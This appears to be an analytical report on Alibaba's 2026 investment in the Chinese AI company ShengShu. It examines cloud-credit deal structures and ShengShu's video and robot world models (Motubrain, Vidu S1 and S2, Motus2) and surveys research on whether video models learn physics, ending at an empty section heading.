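Such silence is normal for Alibaba. It declined to comment on its 2024 investment in Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi chatbot, and had no immediate comment when it led a $600 million round in the AI start-up MiniMax, according to Fortune (2024). Its motives for investing in ShengShu therefore have to be inferred from its other deals and its general statements about its AI business.

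Alibaba's results for the September quarter of 2026 come closest to a stated reason. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba attributed the growth in its cloud business's AI revenue partly to AI labs that train and run models and partly to customers in other industries, including cars, finance and embodied AI. ShengShu fits both descriptions.

### How an investment returns as cloud revenue

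A company that trains video models needs a lot of computing power, which Alibaba Cloud sells. A cloud company that invests in such a customer can get part of its money back in two ways. It can pay cash on the understanding that the start-up will spend it on the investor's servers, as Microsoft and Amazon have done. Or it can pay for some of the shares in cloud credits, which can be used only on its own servers.

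In February 2024, Alibaba led a $1 billion round that valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion. It invested $800 million in the company, just under half of it in credits, according to Futu's *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a repost of a Financial Times report. That split comes from two unnamed people familiar with the deal. Another person said that in Alibaba's deals the money never reaches the start-up but stays in an escrow account, which holds money for an agreed purpose, and that Alibaba can count it as incoming revenue.

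Alibaba's annual report confirms the total investment in Moonshot but not how it was split. It lists about $800 million for about 36 per cent of the company, in preferred shares, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba Reveals Investment Details in Moonshot AI*. At a valuation of $2.5 billion, $800 million would buy only 32 per cent, so Alibaba probably got some of its shares at a lower price.

A cloud company that pays for shares partly in credits can get them for less than their full price and also increase its reported sales. For example, it might buy 100 million yuan of new shares in a start-up with 55 million in cash and 45 million in credits. As the start-up uses the credits, the cloud company records 45 million yuan of revenue. In the September quarter of 2026, Alibaba's cloud business made an adjusted operating profit of 8.84 billion yuan on revenue of 60.97 billion, a margin of about 14.5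 per cent. At that margin, the servers, electricity and other costs of providing 45 million yuan of computing come to about 38.5 million, so the investor gets its shares for about 93.5 million.

The discount is larger if the servers would otherwise have stood idle, and it disappears if another customer would have paid full price for them. In early 2024, idle capacity was a concern for Alibaba. Its cloud business had averaged single-digit growth since 2022, and it owned many Nvidia processors that would lose value when the next generation came out. By the June quarter of 2026, cloud revenue was growing by 45 per cent a year, so Alibaba had much less reason to finance its own customers.

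Start-ups had reason to accept credits because American export controls made advanced processors scarce in China. A Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times that "providing compute is actually more valuable than cash."

Neither company has disclosed whether Alibaba Cloud paid partly in credits, or whether ShengShu agreed to train its models on Alibaba's servers. The limited evidence suggests that ShengShu used several suppliers. Baidu's computing platform supported the training of Vidu in 2024. *Vidu-文生视频API参考*, Alibaba Cloud's instructions for developers, includes sample results from late March 2026, two weeks before the announcement, that link to finished clips on Amazon's cloud storage in China. The links don't show where the model ran, but Amazon was storing clips ordered through Alibaba Cloud, so Alibaba had at least some business to win.

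That business would be small at first. Even if Alibaba Cloud had supplied the entire 2 billion yuan, half of it in credits, and ShengShu had used them all within three months, the credits would have added only 1.6 per cent to a quarter's cloud revenue. Alibaba Cloud would gain more if ShengShu's computing bill grew with its sales for years.

Alibaba also sells Vidu through Model Studio, which offers Q3 Pro, Q3 Turbo and the older Q2 and charges by the second. How Alibaba and ShengShu divide the proceeds is not public. The March samples show that Alibaba did not need to invest to sell Vidu. Investing did not give it exclusive rights either. Cloudflare also sells Q3 Pro, and Q3 arrived on Huawei Cloud in June, ten weeks after the funding announcement, according to 证券时报's *生数科技多模态视频生成大模型Vidu Q3上线华为云*.

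### Insurance for Alibaba's own video models

Alibaba already had its own video models. Its openly available Wan 2.2 was good enough for Zhu's group to build Motus on it, and a newer Alibaba model, HappyHorse-1.0, led a video ranking in the week of the deal. Alibaba may have invested in ShengShu as insurance, even though its own model was ahead at the time.

That would still be a sensible time to do it. Vidu Q3 fell from second place to ninth in under ten weeks, and HappyHorse could be overtaken as quickly. The timing may also be a coincidence. A round of this size usually takes weeks or months to negotiate, so Alibaba may have chosen ShengShu before it knew how HappyHorse would rank.

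Alibaba has also invested in ShengShu's competitors. In September 2025 it led a $60 million round in PixVerse. In July 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and others agreed to put $2.8 billion into Kling AI, Kuaishou's video business, at a valuation of $15 billion, according to Dunya News' *Alibaba, Tencent back Kuaishou's Kling AI in $2.8 billion fundraise* (2026). That was about seven times ShengShu's valuation in April.

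Holding stakes in several companies spreads the risk of backing the wrong one, but it gives Alibaba only limited protection if its own models, Wan and HappyHorse, fall behind. An ordinary minority stake does not give Alibaba the right to use Vidu's technology in those models. If customers left Wan for Vidu, Alibaba would own at most 14.3 per cent of ShengShu, the company that gained them. If they left for ByteDance's Seedance, Alibaba's shares in ShengShu, PixVerse and Kling would probably lose value too.

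### A bet on the share price

Alibaba may simply have expected the shares to rise. *From CXMT to Zhipu AI, Alibaba's strategic investments are paying off* (Chen, 2026) describes a change in how the group invests. Alibaba used to buy control of companies, sometimes with poor results. In 2020 it paid HK$28 billion for a controlling stake in the supermarket chain Sun Art, which led to more than 25 billion yuan in write-downs and losses when it sold the stake. It now prefers minority stakes in companies that make AI models, chips and other parts of the AI supply chain.

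Some of those stakes have risen sharply in value. Alibaba had invested about 7.6 billion yuan in the memory-chip maker CXMT since 2021, and its stake was worth more than 140 billion yuan the day after CXMT's stock market debut in July 2026. Moonshot's valuation rose 14-fold, from $2.5 billion when Alibaba led its round to a reported $35 billion in July 2026, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Alibaba's percentage of Moonshot will have shrunk, however, if it did not buy enough shares in the later rounds.

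These gains also affect Alibaba's accounts. In the September quarter, its net interest and investment income was 73.3 billion yuan, more than its net profit of 64.4 billion, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). The increase in this income came mainly from higher valuations of its shareholdings, and those valuations can fall.

Alibaba could not have known in April how large these gains would be, but it knew that Moonshot's valuation had reached $4.3 billion by December 2025. It also knew that such investments can disappoint, since two other AI developers it had backed, Baichuan AI and 01.AI, had shifted away from building their own foundation models. A financial motive fits the size of the ShengShu stake better than a plan to control the company does. But that motive would fit almost any promising start-up, so it doesn't explain why Alibaba chose one that planned to build a general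 world model.

### A place in robotics

The investment in ShengShu is easier to understand alongside two other moves Alibaba made in early 2026. In February it launched an AI model for powering robots. In March it and Baidu Ventures led a $50 million round in Tripo AI, whose software turns photographs into digital 3D models. Tripo is also developing a world model and moving away from the techniques behind language models.

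PixVerse also belongs in this group because in early 2026 it released what it calls a world model, which lets users direct a video while the system is still generating it. Alibaba therefore had money in three different approaches. In the cup example, PixVerse's would let a user change the scene as the cup moves. Tripo's would produce the cup as an object that a program can view from any side, which is useful for building robot simulators. ShengShu's would predict the robot's push together with the resulting video. If Alibaba did not know which approach would work, small stakes in all three were a cheap way to follow them.

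Alibaba didn't need a stake to use ShengShu's published robot research, however, since anyone can download the weights of Motus. If Alibaba invested partly for robotics, it more likely wanted ShengShu's unpublished models, its contacts with robot makers, or early knowledge of what worked. It is not known whether the deal gives Alibaba access to any of these.

Robots would also bring cloud business. Training a world action model takes a lot of computing, and a robot that sends camera images to a data centre for planning uses more whenever it operates. Alibaba already reports demand from embodied-AI customers, so this motive overlaps with its interest in cloud revenue. Alibaba would not have to make robots itself to benefit.

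### The 2026 rush into world models

ByteDance and the humanoid robot maker Unitree had also begun exploring world models by the time of the deal, according to the Reuters story carried by WDEZ. Much of the money in Alibaba's related deals arrived within a few months, as this list shows. The sums are for whole rounds because Alibaba's own contributions are not public.

| Date | Company | Main product | Size of round | Alibaba's part |
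|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | PixVerse | Video generator | $60 million | Led |
| March 2026 | Tripo AI | 3D models from photographs | $50 million | Led with Baidu Ventures |
| April 2026 | ShengShu | Video generator and robot models | About $293 million | Led |
| July 2026 | Kling AI | Video generator | $2.8 billion | Invested with Tencent and others |

ShengShu's February and July rounds bring its 2026 funding to about $880 million. Adding Tripo and Kling brings the total to about $3.7 billion, three-quarters of it Kling's. Kling belongs in the total only if a plain video generator counts as a world model. Without Kling, the total is about $930 million, nearly all of it ShengShu's.

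Other Chinese companies also raised money for world models, so the total was higher than these sums. Investors were still funding language models, too. Moonshot alone raised $5.5 billion in two rounds in May and July, more than ShengShu, Tripo and Kling combined.

The rush may have influenced Alibaba's timing. ShengShu's reported valuation had risen sharply since February, and an investor that waited risked paying more. But the increase was also a reason to hesitate, because ShengShu had published no general world model results that could justify it.

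### Less than four days of capital spending

The ShengShu round was tiny compared with what Alibaba spends on data centres. In February 2025 the group pledged at least 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade, according to Fortune (2025). Its capital spending was 67.8 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion ($7.5 billion) in the September quarter. Together these equal nearly a third of the pledge, although the quarterly figures cover the whole group.

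东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) gives Alibaba's reasons for the 60 per cent rise in its capital expenditure compared with the September quarter of 2025. The group was adding computing capacity faster, chip components had become more expensive, and it expected AI agents to need more ordinary processors as well as specialised AI chips.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the group might lower its long-term computing target and its overall investment plan, three days after the United States announced new export controls on chips. In September Alibaba was aiming for 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026). Wu now expects cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 per cent in 2027, compared with 53 per cent in the September quarter. Near-term spending is still due to rise, with the heaviest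 investment in 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to 饶.

At the September quarter's rate of capital spending, Alibaba spends 2 billion yuan in less than four days. The four rounds in the table total about $3.2 billion, including other investors' money, which is less than half of that quarter's capital spending. (Buying shares is not capital spending, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.) Alibaba did have a cash outflow of 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter after capital spending, and it had sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. Even so, an investment this small did not need one decisive reason. A modest chance of a profit, a new cloud customer and a look at robotics research could together be enough, so the deal is weak evidence that Alibaba is confident in world models.

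### Does Alibaba pay for its own competition?

The obvious objection to the investment is that ShengShu, like PixVerse and Kling, can use Alibaba's money to take customers from Wan and HappyHorse. Sacra describes a similar conflict at Moonshot, whose Kimi competes with Alibaba's language model, Qwen. The arrangement is also awkward for the start-up, because a cloud company controls access to its customers and can sell them its own model as part of a package. Moonshot has proposed that cloud platforms share the revenue with it when they sell its K3 model.

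Alibaba can earn money on computing whichever model a customer chooses, and its September results support this argument for the investment. The division that contains its foundation-model lab and Qwen apps had an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, while the cloud division made a profit of 8.8 billion. The results don't show video models separately, but if a customer switches from Wan to Vidu and Vidu runs on Alibaba's servers, the profitable cloud division keeps the business.

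If Alibaba had refused to invest, it would probably still have faced ShengShu as a competitor, but without owning a stake in it. ShengShu had raised money without Alibaba in February, and some existing shareholders were ready to invest again in April.

This defence is weaker if Vidu runs mainly on other companies' servers. Alibaba would then be helping a competitor in return for some sales through Model Studio and a possible profit on the shares. The new export controls worsen the conflict because, if Alibaba can't get enough processors, it will have to decide how many to give its own video researchers and how many to rent to ShengShu.

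## April to September 2026: the models built after the round

In April 2026, the month of the Series B round, ShengShu's robotics group published *Motubrain* (Motubrain Team, 2026), the successor to Motus. The new model starts from the trained weights of Vidu, ShengShu's own video generator, instead of the Alibaba video network that Motus used. It is therefore a direct test of whether Vidu can be the base of a robot controller.

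### From Motus to Motubrain

Like Motus, Motubrain gives video and movements separate noise levels, so one network still has the same five uses. Motubrain drops the latent actions, the 14-number stand-ins for unknown movements that Motus partly learned from. It also changes the robot commands, which now describe where the gripper should go relative to where it is, with three numbers for position, six for rotation and one for the opening of the gripper. The command to raise the gripper by five centimetres is therefore the same for any arm. This let the team pool recordings from different two-armed robots, and it reports that 50 to 100 recordings are enough to adapt the model to a new robot.

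Motubrain also accepts any number of camera views and replaces Motus's understanding expert with a stream of text tokens. For long tasks, it has a mode that plans one stretch at a time and keeps real camera frames from earlier stretches as context, whereas Motus planned each stretch from the current frame alone.

On RoboTwin 2.0, the simulator with 50 two-armed tasks, that context was worth about as much as the robot pretraining:

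| Version | Clean scenes, % | Randomised scenes, % |
|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Motubrain, current frame only, no robot pretraining | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| Motubrain, current frame only | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| Motubrain with earlier frames, no robot pretraining | 91.5 | 91.3 |
| Motubrain with earlier frames | 95.8 | 96.1 |

The last row averages 96.0 per cent. Motubrain succeeded in every clean-scene trial on 24 of the 50 tasks, so RoboTwin leaves little room to distinguish good models. Hanging up a mug is still hard. Motubrain did it in 55 per cent of clean trials and 43 per cent of randomised ones, compared with 58 and 62 per cent for Fast-WAM.

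The team also cut the time to make one plan from 4.9 seconds to 0.09. The largest savings came from compiling the program for the processor and from reusing the network's last estimate when consecutive estimates were nearly identical. The program also stops working on the video after a few steps and finishes only the movements, so the robot acts on an incomplete prediction of the future. A cup sliding at 20 centimetres a second moves less than two centimetres in 0.09 seconds. But the team measured this delay on the version that uses only the current frame, not on the one that scored 96 per cent. The model also runs on processors in a data centre, so a real robot depends on its connection to them.

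For the tests on real robots, the team trained Motubrain on 100 recordings per task and scored each step separately. A step earned full marks at the first attempt, 80 per cent after one retry, half after two and nothing after that. Motubrain scored 98.5 out of 100 for pouring a drink with one arm while scooping dumplings with the other, 97.3 for mixing a cocktail in 15 steps and 83.3 for arranging flowers. These scores are averages over five to ten trials, and the team scored no other model on the same tasks. The report describes the robots only as several humanoid platforms and names no manufacturer that uses Motubrain.

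### What 63.77 on WorldArena means

The team also entered Motubrain in *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict what a robot's camera will see. It rates the predicted video on 16 measures in six groups. The overall score is the plain average of the 16, on a scale from 0 to 100, so Motubrain's 63.77 is not a success rate.

It was the highest score on the public leaderboard that the Motubrain Team reproduced, 0.06 points ahead of the FlowWAM model. The last row of this table is calculated from the published figures.

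| Group of measures | Motubrain | FlowWAM | GigaWorld-1 | Wan 2.6 | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 60.3 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 57.4 |
| Motion quality | 62.1 | 40.8 | 39.2 | 45.9 | 30.3 |
| Consistency of content | 59.5 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 68.3 |
| Physics | 59.8 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 42.7 | 46.4 |
| 3D accuracy | 91.4 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 84.7 | 87.0 |
| Controllability | 57.4 | 58.7 | 57.3 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
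| Overall score | 63.8 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 57.8 |
| Average without motion quality | 64.2 | 69.0 | 67.7 | 63.0 | 64.1 |

Motubrain ranks first because of its scores on the three motion measures. Without them it would be fourth, about level with Google's Veo 3.1. One of the three, the flow score, rises with the amount of movement in the picture. The team takes Motubrain's high score as a sign that it avoids producing nearly frozen clips, a real failing of some models. But a robot needs the right amount of movement, so a higher flow score isn't always better.

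Another measure, trajectory accuracy, better distinguishes a world model from a video generator. Motubrain, which received the robot's movements as input, scored 0.48 out of 1. The video generators Wan 2.6 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.12 and 0.11, although their pictures looked as good or better. Motubrain did worse on action following, scoring 2 out of 100, and no model on the leaderboard scored much above 10.

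*WorldArena* also tests whether models are useful for producing training data, judging robot policies and planning actions. Across 14 models, those that made good-looking video were not reliably good at these tasks. According to the Motubrain Team, the correlation between the overall video score and planning success was only 0.36, which would mean that the video score accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in planning success (0.36²).

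The team answers that Motubrain leads on both WorldArena and RoboTwin. But it trained the model further for each test, on 2,500 high-resolution recordings for WorldArena and 27,500 demonstrations for RoboTwin. The results show that the same base model adapts well to both tasks, but they can't show that better predictions caused the better movements. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), published in May, comes closer to testing that link because it uses world models as practice environments for robot policies. It also adds touch and real robots.

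### Vidu S1: video that changes while it plays

In July ShengShu and Tsinghua released Vidu S1, which generates a talking character that the user directs by voice. Vidu Q3 can't do this, however fast it runs. In an ordinary video diffusion model, attention runs in both directions, so the first second of a clip depends on the last. The model has to finish the whole clip before it can show any of it, so the user can't direct the character while watching.

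Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vidu S1*, therefore made the model causal, which means that each piece of video depends only on what came before. For three pieces x₁, x₂ and x₃, and instructions c₁, c₂ and c₃, the probability becomes a chain:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃ ∣ c₁, c₂, c₃) = p(x₁ ∣ c₁) · p(x₂ ∣ x₁, c₁, c₂) · p(x₃ ∣ x₁, x₂, c₁, c₂, c₃)

The user can speak instruction c₃ after watching x₂. The program then removes the noise from x₃ alone, shows it and goes on to the next piece.

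Training took three stages. The researchers first trained an ordinary two-way model of video and sound. They then blocked attention to later pieces and retrained it, giving it either clean or noisy versions of the earlier footage. Finally, they distilled it so that each piece needs only three noise-removal steps. The usual distillation method on its own made the camera drift and the picture degenerate, so they added a second training objective to steady the output.

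Errors build up in a causal model because each new piece of video continues from the model's own output, including its faults. If every second came out 1 per cent brighter than the one before, nobody would notice the change from one second to the next, but after a minute the picture would be 1.8 times as bright (1.01⁶⁰). A face can also change gradually until it looks like someone else's.

Vidu S1 has two defences. The first is a fixed anchor, made up of the user's picture and the first generated piece, which the network can attend to throughout. The second, which Zhang and colleagues call TwinCache, stores a clean version of each finished piece and a grainy one from an intermediate step. In the early steps of generating a new piece, the network uses the grainy version, which preserves the movement but hides small faults in skin or hair. In the last step, it uses the clean version to restore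 the detail.

Apart from the anchor, attention covers only the most recent pieces. This keeps the work per piece constant however long the stream runs, but the model loses anything that happened before the window. If a character hides a cup and reaches for it ten minutes later, the model may have no record of where the cup was.

S1 produces video of 960 × 540 pixels at up to 42 frames a second on several RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues stress the importance of quick reactions but report only this frame rate, and a system can deliver 42 frames a second and still react a second late. They also claim the best result on every measure in a public test of talking faces, though some margins were tiny. For keeping a face recognisable, S1 scored 0.9192 and the commercial service HeyGen 0.9191. In the researchers' own test, however, viewers always preferred S1 to HeyGen at following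 instructions for gestures and movements.

The researchers' commercial argument is that a recorded clip can serve many viewers, while a live conversation serves one. If people watch each recorded clip 100 times on average, and want live video as much as recorded video, live video requires 100 times as much generation. Nobody yet knows whether people want it that much. If they do, the cloud companies will benefit too. At a ShengShu forum in Shanghai that July, Liu Weiguang, who heads Alibaba Cloud's public cloud business, said that world models make new demands on computing and that Alibaba Cloud was ready to supply everything from data to training and deployment (娱乐资本论, 2026, *生数科技全景呈现通用世界模型*).

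### Vidu S2: dancing, live editing and a cup that stays in the hand

Two months later, *Vidu S2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported that S1 was mostly limited to talking heads, had trouble with large movements such as dancing, and could not change the character's appearance once a stream had begun. S2 raises the resolution to 720p, runs at 25 to 42 frames a second, and accepts new reference pictures at any moment, such as a jacket for the character to put on. A second model edits live video, replacing a person's clothes, style, background or whole appearance. It generates each edited frame using the original frame from the same moment, which keeps the movements in sync.

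S2's training also addresses accumulated errors. A model trained only on real footage never sees its own mistakes, so S2 generates a long stretch of video during training. The training program adds new noise to every piece, and the model then cleans the whole stretch in one pass. Training can then use an error in a late piece to correct how the network handles earlier ones.

Part of the control over S2 comes from a separate vision-language model, which turns the user's words into prompts for the video model, checks the generated frames and repeats whatever should stay true. If the user says "pick up a cup, then smile", the prompt for the smile also has to mention that the character is still holding the cup. This is sensible engineering, but it means that some of the scene's state is kept as text outside the video model, while a general world model should be able to keep track of it by itself.

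In the researchers' tests, viewers preferred S2's overall quality to that of a Runway character model in 85.7 per cent of comparisons, and to that of PixVerse and HeyGen in every comparison. The other percentages in the paper's text, such as 71.4, 57.1 and 42.9, are also multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that S2 was compared with each competitor only seven times, or a small multiple of seven. The published ratings by length stop at 90 seconds, and a public benchmark in the same paper runs to three minutes. Neither is long enough to support the claim that S1 can generate unlimited video without drift, and Zhang and colleagues still call background drift a key challenge for endless streams.

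They also tried converting the stream into separate left-eye and right-eye views for virtual-reality headsets. Headsets need sharper pictures than S2 provides. They also need a shorter delay, because a late picture no longer matches the wearer's head movements. Letting the viewer turn and look around a generated scene is still a plan.

### Motus2: trying out a movement before making it

*Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an August report that ShengShu publicised in September, describes a model for robot hands with fingers. The model relies far more on human recordings than Motus did. Its training starts with about 130,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands, of which about 100,500 hours come from a single open collection. Both figures are from before the researchers filtered the material.

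The next stage uses a little more than 100 hours of data to adapt the model to robots. Tens of these hours show people instead of robots. The people work in sensor gloves and wrist trackers, to help match human hands to robot ones.

Motus refines movements and future frames together. Motus2 puts the movement first and splits the decision into three parts:

p(A, Z, Y ∣ c) = p(A ∣ c) · p(Z ∣ c, A) · p(Y ∣ c, A, Z)

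Here c is the instruction and what the robot has seen so far, A is a short series of movements, Z is the video that should follow and Y is a score for progress. In the cup example, the first factor produces a candidate push, the second predicts whether the cup will slide or tip over, and the third scores the result. One network with one set of weights computes all three factors.

To train the rating, Bi and colleagues needed a number for progress. For a stretch of a successful attempt they used

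r = Δt / (T − t)

where Δt is the length of the stretch, t its starting time and T the length of the whole attempt. In a ten-second attempt, the two seconds starting at second 6 score 2 / (10 − 6) = 0.5, because they complete half of what remains. Stretches of failed attempts get the same number with a minus sign. The rule is crude, since it seems to penalise even the good opening moves of an attempt that fails later. It does make failures useful, however. They teach the model what bad movements lead to, and only successful attempts serve as examples to copy.

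The robot can use the ratings to choose its next movement. It generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, carries out the one with the best rating and looks again. The training program can also use the ratings to change the policy. If three imagined pushes get 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the program compares each rating with the average and converts the ratings into weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. It then adjusts the policy to make pushes like the third more likely and pushes like the first less likely, while the second has little effect.

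ShengShu's phrase "self-evolving" refers to this loop. During these updates, the parts that predict and rate stay fixed, and practice takes place in predicted video that starts from recorded situations. If the model wrongly predicts that a cup will survive a hard push, the loop can reinforce pushing hard. Only new attempts on a real robot would expose the mistake.

### What the Motus2 experiments found

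The main test had five tasks, including screwing in a light bulb and placing a phone, with 20 attempts at each on a real robot. Every model received the same training on these tasks.

| Starting point | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 0 |
| Wan, the video generator alone | 0 |
| Wan trained on the human recordings | 51 |
| The same, plus the robot and glove data (Motus2) | 84 |

The zero for π₀.₅ is weak evidence of how far Motus2 is ahead, and the earlier dispute over that model's RoboTwin score is a reason for caution. The other three rows make a much better comparison because they differ only in the earlier training. Knowledge from web video was not enough for any of these tasks. With training on video of human hands and records of how the hands moved, half the attempts succeeded.

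More of it should help further, but slowly. Bi and colleagues trained on between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings made with two-lens cameras and measured how well the model predicted human hand movements it had not seen. With D for the number of hours, they fitted the curve

error ≈ 0.101 − 0.005 · ln D

On this curve, ten times as much data lowers the error from about 0.063 to 0.051, or by less than a fifth. The improvement is steady, whereas Zhu expected scale to bring a jump in ability when ShengShu announced its $500 million B+ round in July. The curve measures predictions of human hands, so it doesn't show how many more light bulbs a robot would screw in.

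The evidence for self-improvement is much thinner. On two tasks with 20 attempts each, the results were:

| Version | Successes in 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| Motus2 | 26 |
| Choosing among imagined movements | 27 |
| Policy updated from imagined movements | 29 |
| Both | 30 |

The results are in the order one would hope for, but four extra successes in 40 attempts could easily be chance, and the experiment doesn't show whether further rounds of practice would add more.

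Bi and colleagues also tested two ways of keeping a long memory, which Motus lacked. On two real-robot tasks that depend on something seen earlier, a version that kept every past frame succeeded in 23 of 40 attempts, while one that compressed the older frames succeeded in 10. Keeping every frame takes more computation as the task gets longer.

Touch sensors raised the number of successes on two other tasks, pulling out a paper cup and tearing paper, from 24 to 29 out of 40. But learning touch from people is difficult. The researchers can't simply transfer touch recordings from a person's glove to a robot's, because a glove produces false signals when the hand inside it bends, and robot fingers differ in length and thickness from human ones.

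### Where the five-level scale puts these models

Zhu's group published its L1 to L5 scale in the same period, and 机器之心 summarises each level as a question. The article assigns levels to the robot models, while this report infers the levels of Vidu and Vidu S1 from the article's description of what they do.

| Level | Question | ShengShu's models |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does the generated course of events hang together? | Vidu |
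| L2 | Does the scene keep responding to the user? | Vidu S1 |
| L3 | Can the model change the physical environment? | Motus, Motubrain |
| L4 | Does the system explore and go on learning by itself? | Motus2 is on the way |
| L5 | Can it organise several agents in an open environment? | None |

The group considers L4 and L5 open problems because models still lack a reliable grasp of cause and physics, lasting memory, learning during use, efficient operation and safe control. The tests of Motus2 support that judgement, since its practice is offline, its best memory needs more computing resources with every frame, and a person still sets every task.

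The group says existing systems have "touched" the first three levels, but that standard is easy to meet. 机器之心's account includes no minimum success rate for reaching a level, so one grasp in a laboratory could count as L3. Vidu S1 also only partly meets L2. An L2 user should be able to change the viewpoint, but S1's developers preferred training footage with a still camera, and S1 responds to spoken directions for a character. The scale is more useful as a work plan than as a measure of progress, because ShengShu's founder designed it and ShengShu's products fill its first three levels.

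### One trained model or one design?

At the Shanghai event in July, ShengShu presented Vidu, Vidu S1 and Motubrain as products of a single general world model, according to 娱乐资本论. The technical reports describe a looser relationship. What matters is where each model's weights came from:

| Model | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Motus, December 2025 | Alibaba's Wan 2.2 and Qwen3-VL |
| Motubrain, April 2026 | Vidu |
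| Vidu S1, July 2026 | A two-way model of video and sound, trained as the first stage |
| Motus2, August 2026 | Alibaba's Wan |

Of these robot models, only Motubrain started from Vidu's trained weights, and the team then trained its copy separately. Motubrain did better than Motus, but it also had a new command format, different data and a memory of earlier frames. The team would have to train Motubrain again from Wan to find out what Vidu contributed, and its report doesn't include that comparison.

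The return to Wan in Motus2 is hard to reconcile with the idea of a shared base. Bi and colleagues don't explain the choice. Wan may have been the convenient option, as it was for Motus, or the work may have begun before Motubrain was ready. ShengShu's most advanced robot model gets its knowledge of web video from its investor's generator, not from Vidu.

The branches share people and methods. Zhu and Bao worked on all the models released after the round. Vidu S1 and Motubrain both train on deliberately degraded earlier frames so that small faults do less harm, and both use 8-bit numbers for speed. Vidu S1 and Motus2 both limit attention to a moving window. Sharing methods saves work, and the robot models benefit from ShengShu's experience with fast video. But improvements to Vidu don't automatically reach Motus2, and none of the reports shows that robot data improved Vidu. By the autumn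 of 2026, ShengShu had a family of related designs and had transferred weights directly from a video model to a robot model once.

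## Do video models learn how the world works?

Zhu regards video generation as the base of ShengShu's whole plan. Once a model can generate a coherent world, he told 科技日报, the steps to interaction and action go much more smoothly, much as a person first forms a basic idea of the world and then refines each movement with practice. Spelled out, the argument makes four claims:

1. Video records how the physical world behaves.
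2. A network can predict video well only if it has learned that behaviour.
3. What the network has learned carries over to choosing actions.
4. More data and computing power will fill the remaining gaps.

The claim that video models learn how the world works has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the network learns something like the laws of physics and can apply them to situations it has never seen. In the weak version, it learns what usually happens, which is still more useful to a robot than starting with nothing. The weak version is enough to justify building Motus on a video generator, but a robot that has to foresee unusual accidents needs something closer to the strong one.

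### 2024: OpenAI's claim and an early test

In February 2024 OpenAI published its technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators*. *A Survey* (2025), a review of robot learning, notes that the report emphasized video generators as engines for simulating the physical world. OpenAI expected larger models to become such simulators, although it admitted that Sora got some basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

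In November 2024, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues) tested whether a video generator could discover a physical law just by watching. The researchers used simple animations of coloured balls, so they knew the correct motion exactly. The animations showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a thrown ball falling. Each model received three frames and generated the rest, and a program compared the balls' speeds with the correct ones.

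On the constant-speed task, the largest of the three main models had an error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the range of the training videos. The measuring program alone accounted for 0.010 of that. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce this error. A mid-sized model had an error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

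The mistakes suggest that the models were imitating the closest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction, because the training videos contained no slow balls. When the training videos had only red balls and blue squares, a red square could turn into a ball. The models were much better at recombining familiar things. In a second set of animations, with four objects drawn from eight types, people judged 67 per cent of the results implausible when training covered six combinations of objects, but 10 per cent when it covered 60.

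Kang and colleagues also found that video images can be too coarse to show what will happen. If a ball is almost exactly as wide as a gap, the difference may be smaller than a pixel, so the video doesn't show whether the ball will fit through. Video therefore records physical behaviour incompletely, even leaving aside weight and force.

Both the claim and the test are now dated. OpenAI has closed Sora, and Kang and colleagues' models had at most 456 million parameters, while one of the models in the 2026 tests has 64 billion. Supporters of video models can also fairly reply that if a model is trained on enough of the world, few situations lie outside its training range, and it can handle many of those by recombining what it has learned.

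### 2025: real experiments and untrained abilities

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that uses real footage instead of animations. It has 66 experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each performed twice and filmed from three angles. A model receives the start of an experiment, as a single image or up to three seconds of video, and generates the next five seconds. A program then compares the result with the real recording, measuring where, when and how much things move.

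Two real takes of the same experiment differ slightly, so the scale sets 100 points as the score of a second real take. Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5. Sora scored 10, although its clips were the hardest to tell from real ones. How real a system's clips looked was largely unrelated to how correctly they showed physical behavior.

Later that year, a Google DeepMind study gave the video camp its best evidence so far. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on 62 kinds of task it had not been specifically trained for, such as finding the edges of objects, simulating tool use and solving mazes. They measured success systematically on seven. In the maze task, the model had to generate a video of an object moving to the goal without crossing a wall. Veo 3 did this at least once in ten attempts for 78 per cent of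 the 5 × 5 mazes, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2.

Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that video models were on the way to becoming general-purpose models for vision, as language models had become for text. The improvement from Veo 2 to Veo 3 supports the claim that better training fills gaps. But a robot carrying a full cup usually gets one attempt rather than ten, and specialised models still did better on many of the tasks.

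### 2026: where the scores stand

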